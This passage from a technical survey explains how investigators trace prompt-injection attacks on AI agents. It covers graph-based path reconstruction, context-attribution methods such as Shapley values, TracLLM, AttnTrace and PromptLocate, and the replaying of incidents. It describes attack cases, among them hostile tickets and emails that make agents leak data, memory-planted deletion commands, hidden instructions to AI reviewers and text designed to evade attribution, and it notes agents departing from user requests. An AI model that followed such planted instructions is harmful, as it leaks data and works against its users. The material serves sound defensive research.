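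Background calls outnumbered attack calls by about 3,000 to 1, but the test was easier than that ratio suggests because AgentTracer was given the harmful event and could ignore most of the log from the start. This narrowing mainly saves time and tokens. When a language model searched the whole history instead, accuracy on a separate set of 100 attacks fell only from 91% to 89%, but the analysis took 31% longer and used 51% more tokens.

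The other two parts matter much more. When the researchers replaced the decision graph with one that linked each tool call to the next in time, accuracy on the same 100 attacks fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of attack calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%. These drops measure what an investigator loses by relying on order. When they kept the graph but asked a language model to judge each step against the user's request, without the structured scope, accuracy fell to 64%.

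AgentTracer needs the agent to record its reasoning before each tool call. Without those records, only the tool calls remain, and Yao and colleagues expect performance to drop as it did with the time-ordered graph. The recorded reasoning may also misstate why the model acted. AgentTracer accepts a stated decision only if a matching tool call succeeded, which confirms the action but not the stated reason. AgentTracer also can't follow an attack into a program that the agent runs, because the program's actions don't appear as separate tool calls.

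### Data flow and authorised plans

Another approach is to trace the data instead of the agent's reasons. Agent-Sentry (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) is a filter that runs while the agent works, but its graph would also be useful afterwards. For every value in a tool call, such as a recipient or an account number, the graph records which earlier text the value came from. Agent-Sentry compares the graph's pattern with those of earlier harmless runs, checks sensitive values against a list of known ones, and sends the remaining uncertain cases to an LLM judge.

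Agent-Sentry can distinguish between two uses of the same address. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the user asks the agent to email a colleague called Lily. In another, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, but hostile text causes the agent to email her. A list of permitted addresses would either allow both emails or block both. Agent-Sentry can block the second because the address came from outside text and the user never asked for an email.

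The agent itself reports where each value came from, and hostile text may influence that report. Agent-Sentry checks whether the value appears in the claimed source, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. An investigator can run the same check by searching the stored texts for the value.

The paper's headline result is that Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of successful injections and allows 95.1% of harmless runs, but the researchers built its rules from the same runs they tested it on. On held-out runs, the same version blocked 93.2% and allowed 87.1%, so it stopped about 13% of harmless runs instead of 5%.

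*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, which compares a graph of what the agent did with a graph of what it may do. A model writes the initial plan of permitted actions from only the user's request and the list of tools, so an attacker can't influence it through outside text. For each important value, the plan specifies which tool may supply it. If a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, the flight code must come from the flight search. When a hostile hotel listing supplies a flight code, AuthGraph detects the mismatch even though booking a flight was part of the task. In one benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent, AuthGraph cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 40% to 1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79% to 76%.

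AuthGraph can't detect an attack when the user told the agent to rely on the poisoned text. Suppose a user asks an agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says her address is in a certain file. If an attacker has changed the address in that file, the agent invites the attacker, even though it used the right tool and took the address from the right place. Wang, Li and Tian excluded such cases from their scores, arguing that the user had chosen to trust the file. Excluding them is defensible when judging whether the agent exceeded its authority, but an investigator still has to explain why a stranger has access to the repository. Comparing the file with an earlier copy would help more than comparing the agent's actions with its plan.

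### A comparison of eight methods

Yao and colleagues also ran AgentTracer and seven other methods on the same 100 attacks. Codex and OpenClaw are general-purpose agents that traced the attacks directly from the logs. AgentArmor checks a graph of control and data dependencies against security rules, and ARGUS tests which pieces of context influenced the event.

| Method | Injection points found | Attack calls recovered | Reported calls that belonged to the attack |
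|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| Codex | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| ARGUS | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 45% | 50% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| Agent-BOM | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |

AgentTracer's 18-point lead in finding the injection point is too large to be due to chance. AgentArmor recovered more of each attack, but nearly half of the calls it reported were benign. AgentArmor may still suit an investigator who would rather discard extra lines than miss an access key.

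The scores make the ranking look more certain than it is. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the other methods from published descriptions, and several were designed for other tasks. AuthGraph is meant to stop an attack in progress, and NeuroTaint's own benchmark tests whether outside text reached a particular action, which doesn't require recovering the whole chain. NeuroTaint scored over 90% for both precision and recall on that benchmark, so its 40% here probably reflects the change of task as much as the quality of the tool.

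### Hostile text stored in memory

Suppose the support agent had saved the false procedure in its long-term memory and sent the price list twelve days later, while helping a different employee. Backward tracing would lead from the price list to the memory entry and stop, because the ticket is not in the later session's log. AgentTracer's basic rule would probably not attribute the leak to injection, since the path starts inside the company's own system. The investigator would have to find the session that wrote the entry and start a second trace there.

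Li, Zhang and colleagues reproduced an attack of this kind. A deletion command disguised as a maintenance rule entered an agent's memory as a user preference. In a later session, the agent retrieved that entry and deleted its own workspace. Agent-BOM had recorded both the write to memory and the later read, so it connected the deletion to the planted command through the memory entry.

NeuroTaint stores a label with each memory entry that identifies the outside source, and restores the label when the agent retrieves the entry. This helps, but flows through memory remain hard to trace. On Mem0, a memory system for agents, Cai and colleagues found seven of ten flows, the lowest share among the 20 frameworks they tested. Yao and colleagues tested an extension of AgentTracer on 45 attacks that crossed sessions and found the injection point in more than 85% of them, though they consider the sample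 too small for a general conclusion.

### Steps that exchange no data

The support agent used no value from the ticket when it turned off the notices. Clearing the working memory in the repository attack also used no untrusted value, because that tool takes no arguments. A graph that tracks only data cannot connect these steps to the rest of the attack. Sequeira and Iqbal assume that every injected action uses at least one value from untrusted text, but these steps do not. Agent-Sentry might still detect an unusual sequence of tools, but the origin of the data would not help it.

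AgentTracer can link these steps through the agent's recorded reasons, but the link is only as reliable as that record, and no other evidence supports line 6 of the support log. AgentTracer also works backward from the event it receives, so it can miss steps that the event didn't depend on or that came later. If the alert in the repository attack had been about the new access key, the path would have ended there and left out the cleared memory.

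NeuroTaint instead uses a language model to estimate whether the agent would have taken the same action if the outside text had been neutral. It detected 37 of 40 such cases in its benchmark. An investigator can test the estimate by running the request again without the text.

### An agent's own mistake

Agents also go wrong without any attacker. Yao and colleagues ran AgentTracer's scope check on 394 decisions from 100 logs that contained no injection, and it flagged 38 as deviations. On review, 25 of these were real departures from what the user had asked. The other 13 were errors by the checker, a false-positive rate of 3.52% on the 369 legitimate decisions.

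This is why AgentTracer reports an injection only if an unbroken path of deviations leads from outside content to the harmful event. A single false flag rarely produces such a path. But the researchers did not run the full trace on these logs, and their other tests measured detection rates only on real attacks, where a tool that attributed every harmful event to injection would score 100%. It is therefore unknown how often AgentTracer would wrongly attribute an agent's mistake to an injection.

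Even a complete path doesn't prove an attack. If ticket 4471 had contained only a customer's question about what partners pay, instead of a false procedure, and the agent had responded by sending the price list, the graph would still show an unauthorised search and an unauthorised file, with a ticket at the start. AgentTracer would probably report an injection, because its rule depends on where the path starts and not on the content of the text there.

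The investigator has to read the ticket, and AuthGraph offers a useful standard for judging it. Its LLM check may attribute a value from an expected source to an injection only if it can quote the sentence that demanded that value. That standard would clear the customer's question, but it would also clear the same question from an attacker who had guessed how the agent would respond. If the question also appeared in a dozen tickets from newly created accounts, an attack would be the more likely explanation.

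## Finding the text that caused the output

Context attribution estimates how much each piece of the model's input contributed to a given output. In the budget email attack, it could show which of the ten emails made the model write to a stranger.

Attribution, detection and path reconstruction are separate tasks, though people can confuse them. Suppose two of the ten emails contain hostile instructions and the model followed only one. A detector should flag both, because it evaluates the text and not its effect. Attribution should identify the email the model followed. Path reconstruction, the task for which Yao and colleagues built AgentTracer, should show what the assistant did next. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *PIShield* that an investigator has to detect that something went wrong before attributing it to a text.

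### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one passage from the context and measures how much less likely the output becomes. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so software that can read those probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of a whole recorded output. Let I be the instructions, T the set of passages and O the part of the output under investigation, here the stranger's address in the tool call. The score of passage i is

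s(i) = p(O | I, T) − p(O | I, T without i).

Suppose the model writes that address with probability 0.90 when it reads all ten emails and 0.03 when the seventh is removed. The seventh email's score is the difference, 0.87. Removing the weekly newsletter leaves the probability at 0.90, so the newsletter scores 0.

Now suppose the attacker sent two hostile emails, either of which can cause the output alone. When the software removes one, the other still works and the probability stays at 0.90, so both emails score 0, the same as the newsletter. An attacker can defeat leave-one-out just by sending the email twice.

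In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted the same hostile instruction five times in long documents, then used each attribution method to identify the five passages most responsible for the output. With leave-one-out, only 17% to 21% of the identified passages were hostile.

The opposite test gives the model each passage alone. Both hostile emails score highly in this test, but it fails when an attack needs two passages together. For example, two emails might cause a leak only in combination if one describes an outside address as the company's new archive and the other asks for budget summaries to be sent to the archive.

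### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles both cases. It imagines adding the passages to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the increase in probability that each passage brings when it arrives:

φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with i) − v(R) ]

The sum runs over every set R of passages that doesn't contain i. |R| is the number of passages in R, n is the total number of passages, and v(R) is the probability of the output when the model reads only the passages in R. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n passages in which exactly the passages in R come before i.

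Take the two hostile emails, A and B, and simplify the probabilities to 1 and 0. The other emails make no difference, so n can be 2, and each fraction is then ½:

φ(A) = ½ × [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)] = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

Email B also gets ½, and the newsletter gets 0 because it adds nothing in any order.

| Case | Score when removed | Score when alone | Shapley value |
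|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile email | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two, either is enough | 0 each | 1 each | ½ each |
| Two, both needed | 1 each | 0 each | ½ each |

The Shapley value identifies the emails in every row, but it is the same in the last two rows, which require different responses. To stop the attack, staff have to delete both emails if either one is enough to cause it, but only one if the attack needs both. An investigator who has found the two emails by their Shapley values can use the simpler tests to tell which case it is.

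Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model once for every possible set of emails or passages. Ten emails form 1,024 sets, and 200 passages form about 10⁶⁰, too many for any computer to run. In practice, software samples a few random orders of the passages. Even then, an 18,400-word document cut into 100-word passages takes about 184 runs per order. With 20 orders, computing sampled Shapley values took more than 70 minutes per output on documents of that length.

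Asking the model which passages it used would be far quicker, but the attacker can influence its answer. Wang and colleagues planted false statements among search results, then asked GPT-4o to cite the passages behind an answer based on them. On one dataset, 88% of its citations were correct, but this fell to 50% after they added a request not to cite the planted passages. The same kind of request in the EchoLeak email kept it out of Copilot's list of sources.

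### TracLLM

TracLLM makes Shapley values cheaper by discarding most of the context early. The investigator first chooses how many passages to look for, five by default. The software then works through these steps:

1. It halves the context repeatedly until it has more than five groups of passages, which in practice means eight.
2. It scores each group as if it were a single passage and keeps the best five.
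3. It halves each of those and scores the halves, and continues until every group is a single passage.

A document of 184 passages starts as eight groups of 23 and takes six rounds, or at most 58 runs per random order instead of 184. The later runs are also shorter because most of the text has been removed by then.

Two adjustments to the scores improve accuracy. First, TracLLM averages only the highest 20% of a passage's increases across the orders, because a passage that works only in combination adds nothing when it comes before its partner, which lowers its full average. Second, TracLLM runs the whole search with leave-one-out, with each passage alone and with Shapley values, and gives each passage its highest score from the three. As a result, the final scores can be used to rank passages but not to divide responsibility among them. In the example with two emails, each would score 1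 instead of ½.

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 100 documents from each of three collections (Wikipedia paragraphs, stories and meeting transcripts). Of the passages TracLLM named, 94% to 98% were hostile (precision), and it named 77% to 84% of all the hostile passages (recall). The recall figure understates its performance because TracLLM could name only five passages, and there were often about six hostile ones, since some planted instructions ran across the boundary between two passages. Deleting the named passages is a more direct check. In a version of the test with three planted instructions, this cut the attack's success rate from 77–96% to 3% or less.

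Each trace took six to eleven minutes on a server with four A100 processors, which is too slow for a live filter. When a closed model's probabilities aren't available, TracLLM can instead compare the wording of each new output with that of the recorded one. This version found 90% of the hostile passages for GPT-4o-mini.

Testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM in the main experiment and took about five seconds. TracLLM was better when there was only one planted instruction, with a recall of 93% against 84%, and far better when two planted passages had to work together, with 95% against 14%. An investigator could therefore start with the quick test and turn to TracLLM if no single passage reproduces the output.

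Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM with Shapley values will always find the responsible passages, provided that it looks for enough of them and that either any one of them is enough to cause the output or all of them are needed. Real attacks can fit neither case, for example when one email is enough alone and two others work only as a pair. The proof also assumes that a model either always or never produces the output from a given input, while a real model may produce it 60% of the time.

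They mention two further limits. A long output has to be broken into statements that are traced separately. The output may also come from the model's training rather than the context, which they suggest checking by measuring how likely the output is with no context.

### AttnTrace

Most of the same group then developed a faster method, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). It uses attention weights, the numbers inside a model that set how much information each token takes from each earlier one. AttnTrace gives the model the context followed by the recorded output, then reads the weights from the output back to each passage. This requires an open model, but not a separate run for every passage.

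Averaging the weights over a whole passage works only moderately well, for two reasons. First, attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, where the model seems to gather the meaning of a sentence, and the weights on the other tokens are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest weights in each passage. Second, attention spreads out when several passages could each cause the same output, so sending a hostile email twice would weaken the signal from each copy. AttnTrace reduces this effect by drawing 30 random samples of the context, each containing 40% of the passages, and averaging each passage's scores. In many samples, a hostile passage appears with few of the passages that compete with it, so it gets more of the attention.

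The table compares the methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The first test used documents of about 11,000 words with a hostile instruction planted five times. The second used 50 search results per question, with false statements planted among them.

| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Seconds | Precision, false statements | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192 | 27% | 27 |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 4 | 77% | 2 |
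| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 68% | 456 | 75% | 146 |
| Asking the model | 22% | 2 | 68% | 1 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 | 80% | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 | 95% | 8 |

AttnTrace also works on attacks that need several passages. When an attack needed two, AttnTrace found 98% of the passages, as did TracLLM. When Wang and colleagues split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them, AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the pieces among its top five passages and 88% to 98% among its top ten. More than half of those ten passages were harmless, so someone would have to read all ten.

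An attacker who knows how AttnTrace works might try to write text that controls the output while drawing little of the model's attention. The team used an automated search to look for such text, and made evasion easier by limiting AttnTrace to one of the model's layers, which the attacker knew. The attacks controlled the output at least 94% of the time, and AttnTrace identified the hostile text in every successful attack. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one small model and one search method, and a better search might find text that AttnTrace misses.

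The paper also includes a realistic case, based on some researchers' practice of hiding instructions in their papers, in white or tiny type, that ask any AI reviewer for a favourable review. GPT-4o-mini reviewed one such paper, 18,350 words long, and strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace, using Llama in place of GPT-4o-mini, took 36 seconds and gave its top rank to the 100-word passage that contained the hidden instruction.

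These results may overstate how well every method in the table works, because the planted instruction contained the exact wrong answer the model gave. In the TracLLM paper, a method that only compared the meaning of each passage with that of the output reached 72% precision on the same documents. This was higher than the precision of sampled Shapley values, even though the method used no information about what influenced the model. Attribution would probably be harder when the hostile text and the output share few words, such as when an email gets an assistant to delete a folder that the email never names.

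Dividing the context into fixed passages can also cut an instruction in half. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sliding a small window along the context, finding the places with the most attention and keeping the text around them. A second model then decides whether that text is an attack, using written rules that a company can change. One suggested rule allows instructions from a source the user named, such as an email from Alice that the user asked the agent to read. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, the method cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. AgentWatcher is a live filter, but an investigator can also ask separately which text influenced the output and whether it was hostile.

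### PromptLocate

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches a contaminated text for the injected part without considering what the application's model did. It therefore needs no access to that model, only two small open ones.

It first splits the text into segments by comparing the numerical representations of neighbouring words and starting a new segment where two words are unrelated enough. A segment can therefore start in the middle of a sentence, which matters because an attacker may add an instruction to the end of a harmless sentence.

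Next, a detector looks for segments that contain instructions. The detector is a model told to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows. If it fails to repeat the string, the text probably contained an instruction that diverted it. Single segments are often too short to cause this failure, so PromptLocate tests the first half of the text, then a shorter or longer stretch depending on the result, until it finds the shortest opening stretch that the detector flags. It marks and removes the last segment of that stretch, then repeats the search until the detector flags nothing more.

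The third step looks for material that the hostile instruction was meant to work on, such as a false complaint for the model to repeat. This contains no instruction, so the detector tends to miss it. PromptLocate examines the segments after each marked one and uses GPT-2, an early language model, to test whether they fit their surroundings:

score = log p(later text | earlier text) − log p(later text | earlier text and suspect segments)

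A positive score means that the suspect segments made the later text less likely, which suggests that they don't belong. PromptLocate marks the shortest run of segments that has a positive score, as long as the detector doesn't flag the remaining text.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on seven attacks, with 4,900 contaminated texts for each. At least 95% of the words the method marked were injected, and it found at least 95% of the injected words. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, it found between 73% and 96% of the injected words, depending on the type of task. The lowest figure came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat app, but deleting the marked words there still cut the attack success rate from 92% to 5%. An average text took 11 seconds on a modest graphics processor. *RedVisor* (2026) criticises the repeated scanning as too slow for a live defence.

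Their product-review experiment is closest to an actual investigation. For each of 30 products, they took seven genuine reviews and added three hostile ones. They split an instruction across the three hostile reviews to make a model's summary mention poor quality. Each review belongs to a user, so finding the hostile reviews also identifies the accounts that posted them.

| Method | Genuine reviews wrongly flagged | Hostile reviews missed |
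|---|---|---|
| Standard detector on each review | 60% | 69% |
| Detector retrained on fragments, on each review | 44% | 32% |
| PromptLocate | 1% | 2% |

These figures are for the first of two attacks. In the second, PromptLocate flagged no genuine reviews and missed 4% of the hostile ones. Flagging 1% of the 210 genuine reviews means wrongly accusing about two customers. The first attack changed the summary for 30% of the products and the second for 57%, so many of the hostile reviews that PromptLocate found had no visible effect. Finding a hostile review is enough to ban the account that posted it, but doesn't show whether that review changed the summary.

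The team also designed eight attacks against the method's steps, for example by scattering full stops through the instruction or mixing genuine text into the injected material. PromptLocate became somewhat less accurate, but deleting the text it found still reduced the attack success rate to 9% or less. These tests assume the text is already known to be contaminated. If a company relies on the detector to find contaminated texts, an attack that fools the detector never reaches PromptLocate.

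Long texts are a bigger weakness. In AttnTrace's tests on documents of about 11,000 words, 93% of the tokens that PromptLocate marked were harmless. AttnTrace suggests that the detector may be the cause, because it was not trained on long texts. The same detector flagged every harmless long document when given the full text. When given only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless documents and missed at most 21% of the attacks. For long contexts, it therefore makes sense to run attribution first and look for instructions only in the few passages that most influenced the output.

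An element injected into a web page often doesn't fit the rest of the page, which gives investigators another clue. *WebSentinel* (2026) describes a method that compares each suspicious segment with the whole page and looks for signs such as a pop-up unrelated to the site or a second form for data the page already collects.

### False statements that contain no instruction

An attacker can mislead a model without giving it an instruction. If someone changes a supplier's price in a shared document, an assistant that reads the document will repeat the wrong price while doing exactly what its user asked. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that PromptLocate is unlikely to catch this kind of attack, because there is no instruction to find. They give the example of a book review that begins with praise and then criticises the plot. The criticism could be an attacker's addition or the reviewer's real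 opinion, and you can't tell which from the text alone.

Attribution works better on such cases because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. In the tests with false statements, AttnTrace's precision was between 89% and 96%. But a true statement that leads to a true answer scores just as highly, so the investigator still has to check the facts. Even a false statement may not be part of an attack. When Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue in their pizza sauce, attribution could have led an investigator to the source, which was a joke on Reddit.

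### When the model is closed

When an application uses a model whose weights only the supplier can inspect, as many do, AttnTrace needs an open model to read the same context and the recorded answer instead. Using Llama 3.1 8B to trace answers from GPT-5, AttnTrace found 92% of the hostile passages. Deleting the five passages it identified cut the attack success rate from 60% to 0%.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution, because it found that two models can give the same answer for different reasons. The study compared eleven open and closed models on 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, deleting one sentence at a time and measuring how each model's confidence changed. It measured agreement with r², which is 0 when one model's results don't help predict another's and 1 when they predict them perfectly. Between open and closed models, the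 typical r² was 0.67 for the answers but 0.40 for the effects of deleting sentences.

Attention looked even less reliable. The open models attended to much the same sentences, with a typical r² of 0.90, but attention explained less than 1% of the variation in the effect of deleting a sentence. AttnTrace's results seem to contradict this, probably because the two studies set different tasks. A planted command that dictates the answer stands out to almost any model, while the sentences in an ordinary passage each have a small effect that varies between models. AttnTrace also filters the attention weights and takes repeated samples, whereas Chlenski and colleagues used simpler summaries of attention.

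A stand-in model is therefore useful for finding likely causes when one text dominated the output, but poor at comparing the influence of several ordinary documents. Once it has produced a shortlist, the investigator can remove those passages and query the original model, though this may return only the new output, without probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families for this reason. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead builds a substitute to approximate a particular closed model, and its tests include GPT-4o-mini.

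### What a high score proves

A high leave-one-out score, measured on the original model with the recorded context, is evidence that a passage caused the output, but only in the sense that the model would have been less likely to produce the output without it. An attention score doesn't establish even that, because it is computed without removing the passage. A score measured on a substitute model describes that model and may not hold for the original.

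None of these scores shows that a passage is hostile. Suppose the investigator traces the whole tool call in the budget email attack, including the figure in the message, which came from a manager's ordinary email. Without the manager's email the model could not have written the figure, and without the attacker's email it would not have sent it. Each email therefore gets a Shapley value of ½, although the manager did nothing wrong. Tracing only the stranger's address would single out the attacker's email, so the investigator should trace the harmful part of the output that nobody asked for.

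Even a well-chosen output can leave the cause unclear. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that tests whether an agent would still make a tool call if the outside text had less power to command it. Attackers who could adapt to the defence had up to 500 attempts per case, and their few successes came from text that used no commanding language and had a goal overlapping with something the user's task might plausibly allow. The hostile text and the user's request then both support the action, so no score can separate them cleanly.

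A low score doesn't rule out a passage either, because the attacker may have sent the same email twice. To check, the investigator can remove all the suspect passages together. If the stranger's address still appears in the output, at least one more source remains, either elsewhere in the context or in the model itself. When Wang and colleagues planted ten hostile instructions in each document and repeated TracLLM until the output changed, they needed about two rounds on average.

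## Re-running the incident

Attribution can show which email made an assistant write to a stranger, but not how often that email would work or which filter setting would have stopped it. To find out, an investigator can replay the recorded request, which means running it again either unchanged or with one element altered.

### What a replay is for

An investigator may want to reproduce the output word for word. A match suggests that the record is complete, since a missing email or the wrong model version would probably have changed the answer. A looser goal is to reproduce the harmful effect, which in the budget email attack means that the assistant sends the figure to the outside address, in any wording. An investigator can also replay the incident with one layer changed, for instance with the data loss filter set to block, to test what would have happened.

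A replay can reproduce the effects of a run without matching its recorded text. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two ways of reconstructing failed agent runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. The two differed greatly when a replay had to match the recorded text exactly, but most of the difference disappeared when only the checked database changes and the result of an automatic test had to match. A replay may also print the right text while hidden parts of the program's state differ.

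*NovaFabric* (2026) separates test replay, which calls a live model again, from forensic replay, which reconstructs the original run from a sealed record. Forensic replay shows what happened during the incident, but it can't show what a different filter setting would have done. In June 2026, *NovaFabric* reviewed the documentation of eleven tracing tools and found none that offered forensic replay.

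### What has to stay the same

To replay the budget email attack, the investigator needs the same model version, the same filters with their thresholds and modes, the exact assembled context, the tool results and the sampling settings. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes software that collects most of this in a "replay bundle". The software records every model request and response and every tool call and result while the agents work. It then adds their order, their dependencies and the configuration needed to restart the system.

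The investigator should feed the recorded tool results back to the model, because searching the live mailbox would return the mailbox's current contents. They should also replace the live email tool, which may leak the figure a second time, with one that logs emails instead of sending them.

A replay can use recorded results only while the model makes the same calls as it did originally. If the model searches for "Q2 forecast" when it originally searched for "Q2 budget", the record has no result for that search, and the investigator needs a restored copy of the mailbox from the day of the incident.

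Providers also restrict what an investigator can alter. Many current models write out reasoning before they act, and the application has to return that reasoning with each tool result. Anthropic rejects a request if the reasoning has been edited, reordered or partly removed, so an investigator can't delete one suspicious sentence from it to see whether the model still makes the same tool call. OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that GPT-6.2 changed how the company's interface preserves reasoning when a developer edits an earlier part of the conversation, so removing an email from an early turn may also change what reasoning is preserved.

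### Why the same input gives different outputs

Re-running the incident can give a different result, mainly because the software samples each token at random from the model's probabilities. An assistant might call the email tool in 30% of runs and write a harmless summary in the rest. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make every run the same.

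Re-running the same prompt often doesn't produce the same text, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A language model does billions of such additions, and their order can vary between runs. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and all the text after that point may change.

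Horace He and colleagues attributed most of this variation to server load in a post published on 10 September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the additions. Many engineers had blamed processors that do thousands of calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. As Willison (2025) recounts, He and colleagues found that a typical run of an LLM contains no operation whose result depends on which calculation finishes first.

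*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of batching by sending the same request alongside different ones. Under ordinary batching, pairs of runs produced identical text only 53% of the time. In a separate study of 188 queries that asked a model to call a function, changing the other requests in the batch altered the call in two cases. The exact text therefore often changes between runs while the action usually stays the same, but an attack could still succeed or fail because of other users' requests in the same batch. A customer of a hosted model has no record of those requests and can't recreate the batch.

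Qi and colleagues also found numerical differences on one type of processor when a request ran alone, without batching. At the 280th step, the score of one candidate token changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead. The differences stopped when they disabled one component of the processor's software.

### Making runs repeatable

He's team rewrote the relevant calculations so that their order no longer depends on the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 repeated runs then gave identical output, at an overhead of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running LLMs, built on this work in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and reduced the overhead to about 34%. vLLM, another such program, has a similar mode, which its *Batch Invariance* documentation describes as a beta feature,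 listing the models its developers have tested.

These modes slow servers down, which has kept them out of most live services. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing repeatable output forced its whole batch onto the slower calculations and cut the server's throughput by 56%. Its own method runs requests the fast way, checks the results and redoes those that differ. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape, and BlockLock fixes the shape only for the requests that need repeatable output. One version of BlockLock added less than 1% to response times compared with standard batching. A company might accept that delay for every request that could send an email.

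Repeatability still has to be tested on the model in question. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the batch, how the server divides a long prompt, and whether it reuses earlier work. With a small Llama model, vLLM's special mode gave identical token scores in all 784 comparisons. With a small Gemma model and the same attention software, the scores matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons across batches, and in none of 90 when the prompt was divided differently. Different scores don't always change the text. Their system, Vosti, matched in every test on seven models.

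An investigator can easily misread repeatable replays. If the live service was not in a repeatable mode on the day of the attack, turning that mode on afterwards produces one consistent output, which may not be the one that caused the harm. A hundred identical replays also count as only one observation, because they all produce the same output. Estimating how often an attack works requires replays with different seeds.

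### Hosted models

Customers of a hosted model have less control. OpenAI offered a seed setting, which its *Advanced usage* says makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic". It also offered a fingerprint that changes when the company alters its systems. Microsoft, which offers both, warns that responses, especially long ones, can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. A user's forum post, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI's newer interface has no seed setting.

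Some recent models don't let customers set the temperature. OpenAI accepts no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra and doesn't return token probabilities. *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings Anthropic removed from the October 2026 version of its interface. An investigator using these models can't switch the randomness off, so they have to estimate how often the attack works.

The model may also have changed since the attack. OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and the company updated it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A September log that records only that name doesn't identify a model anyone can call today. Even a specific name can be unreliable. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images and advised customers to repeat their tests.

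An incident is even harder to re-run once the provider has retired the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to it fail after retirement. It announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. A company that discovered a September attack in December could no longer replay it on that model through Anthropic's own service. OpenAI publishes similar shutdown dates, including 1 April 2027 for the dated version of GPT-5.1.

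If Anthropic has retired the model, the investigator may still be able to run it on Amazon Bedrock, which sets its own retirement dates for Claude models. Anthropic has also committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make past models available again, but customers can't use these stored models now.

The investigator can do much of the investigation without the original model, by giving the stored emails to the input classifier and the recorded tool call to the permission check and the data loss filter. The investigator needs the original model only to test how it would have behaved. A replay on its successor tests whether the application is still vulnerable. If the new model ignores the hostile email, that isn't evidence that the old one did.

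### How many replays are enough

Suppose an investigator replays the budget email attack 20 times and the assistant never sends the figure. It would be tempting to conclude that the email was harmless. If p is the chance that the attack works in a single replay, and the replays are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack fails in all 20 re-runs, its success rate is at most about 14%, with 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of 20 straight failures is 5% (1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14). An attack that works one time in ten still has about a 12% chance of failing all 20 times.

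The same formula gives the number of replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing an attack work at least once.

| Success rate of the attack | Replays needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

A 2% leak rate matters because an attacker can send many copies of the email. If the same email is in forty other mailboxes and each owner asks the assistant one relevant question, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

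Comparing two versions of an application takes more replays than most people expect. Suppose the attack works in 6 of 20 replays with the original system prompt and in 3 of 20 after someone removes a line. The rate has halved, but if the line made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 45% of such tests. If the attack instead worked in 60 of 200 replays and then 30 of 200, a gap that large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

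All of this assumes that the replays resemble the original incident. If the investigator has lost one of the ten emails, the 149 failures may be due to the missing email.

### Testing each layer

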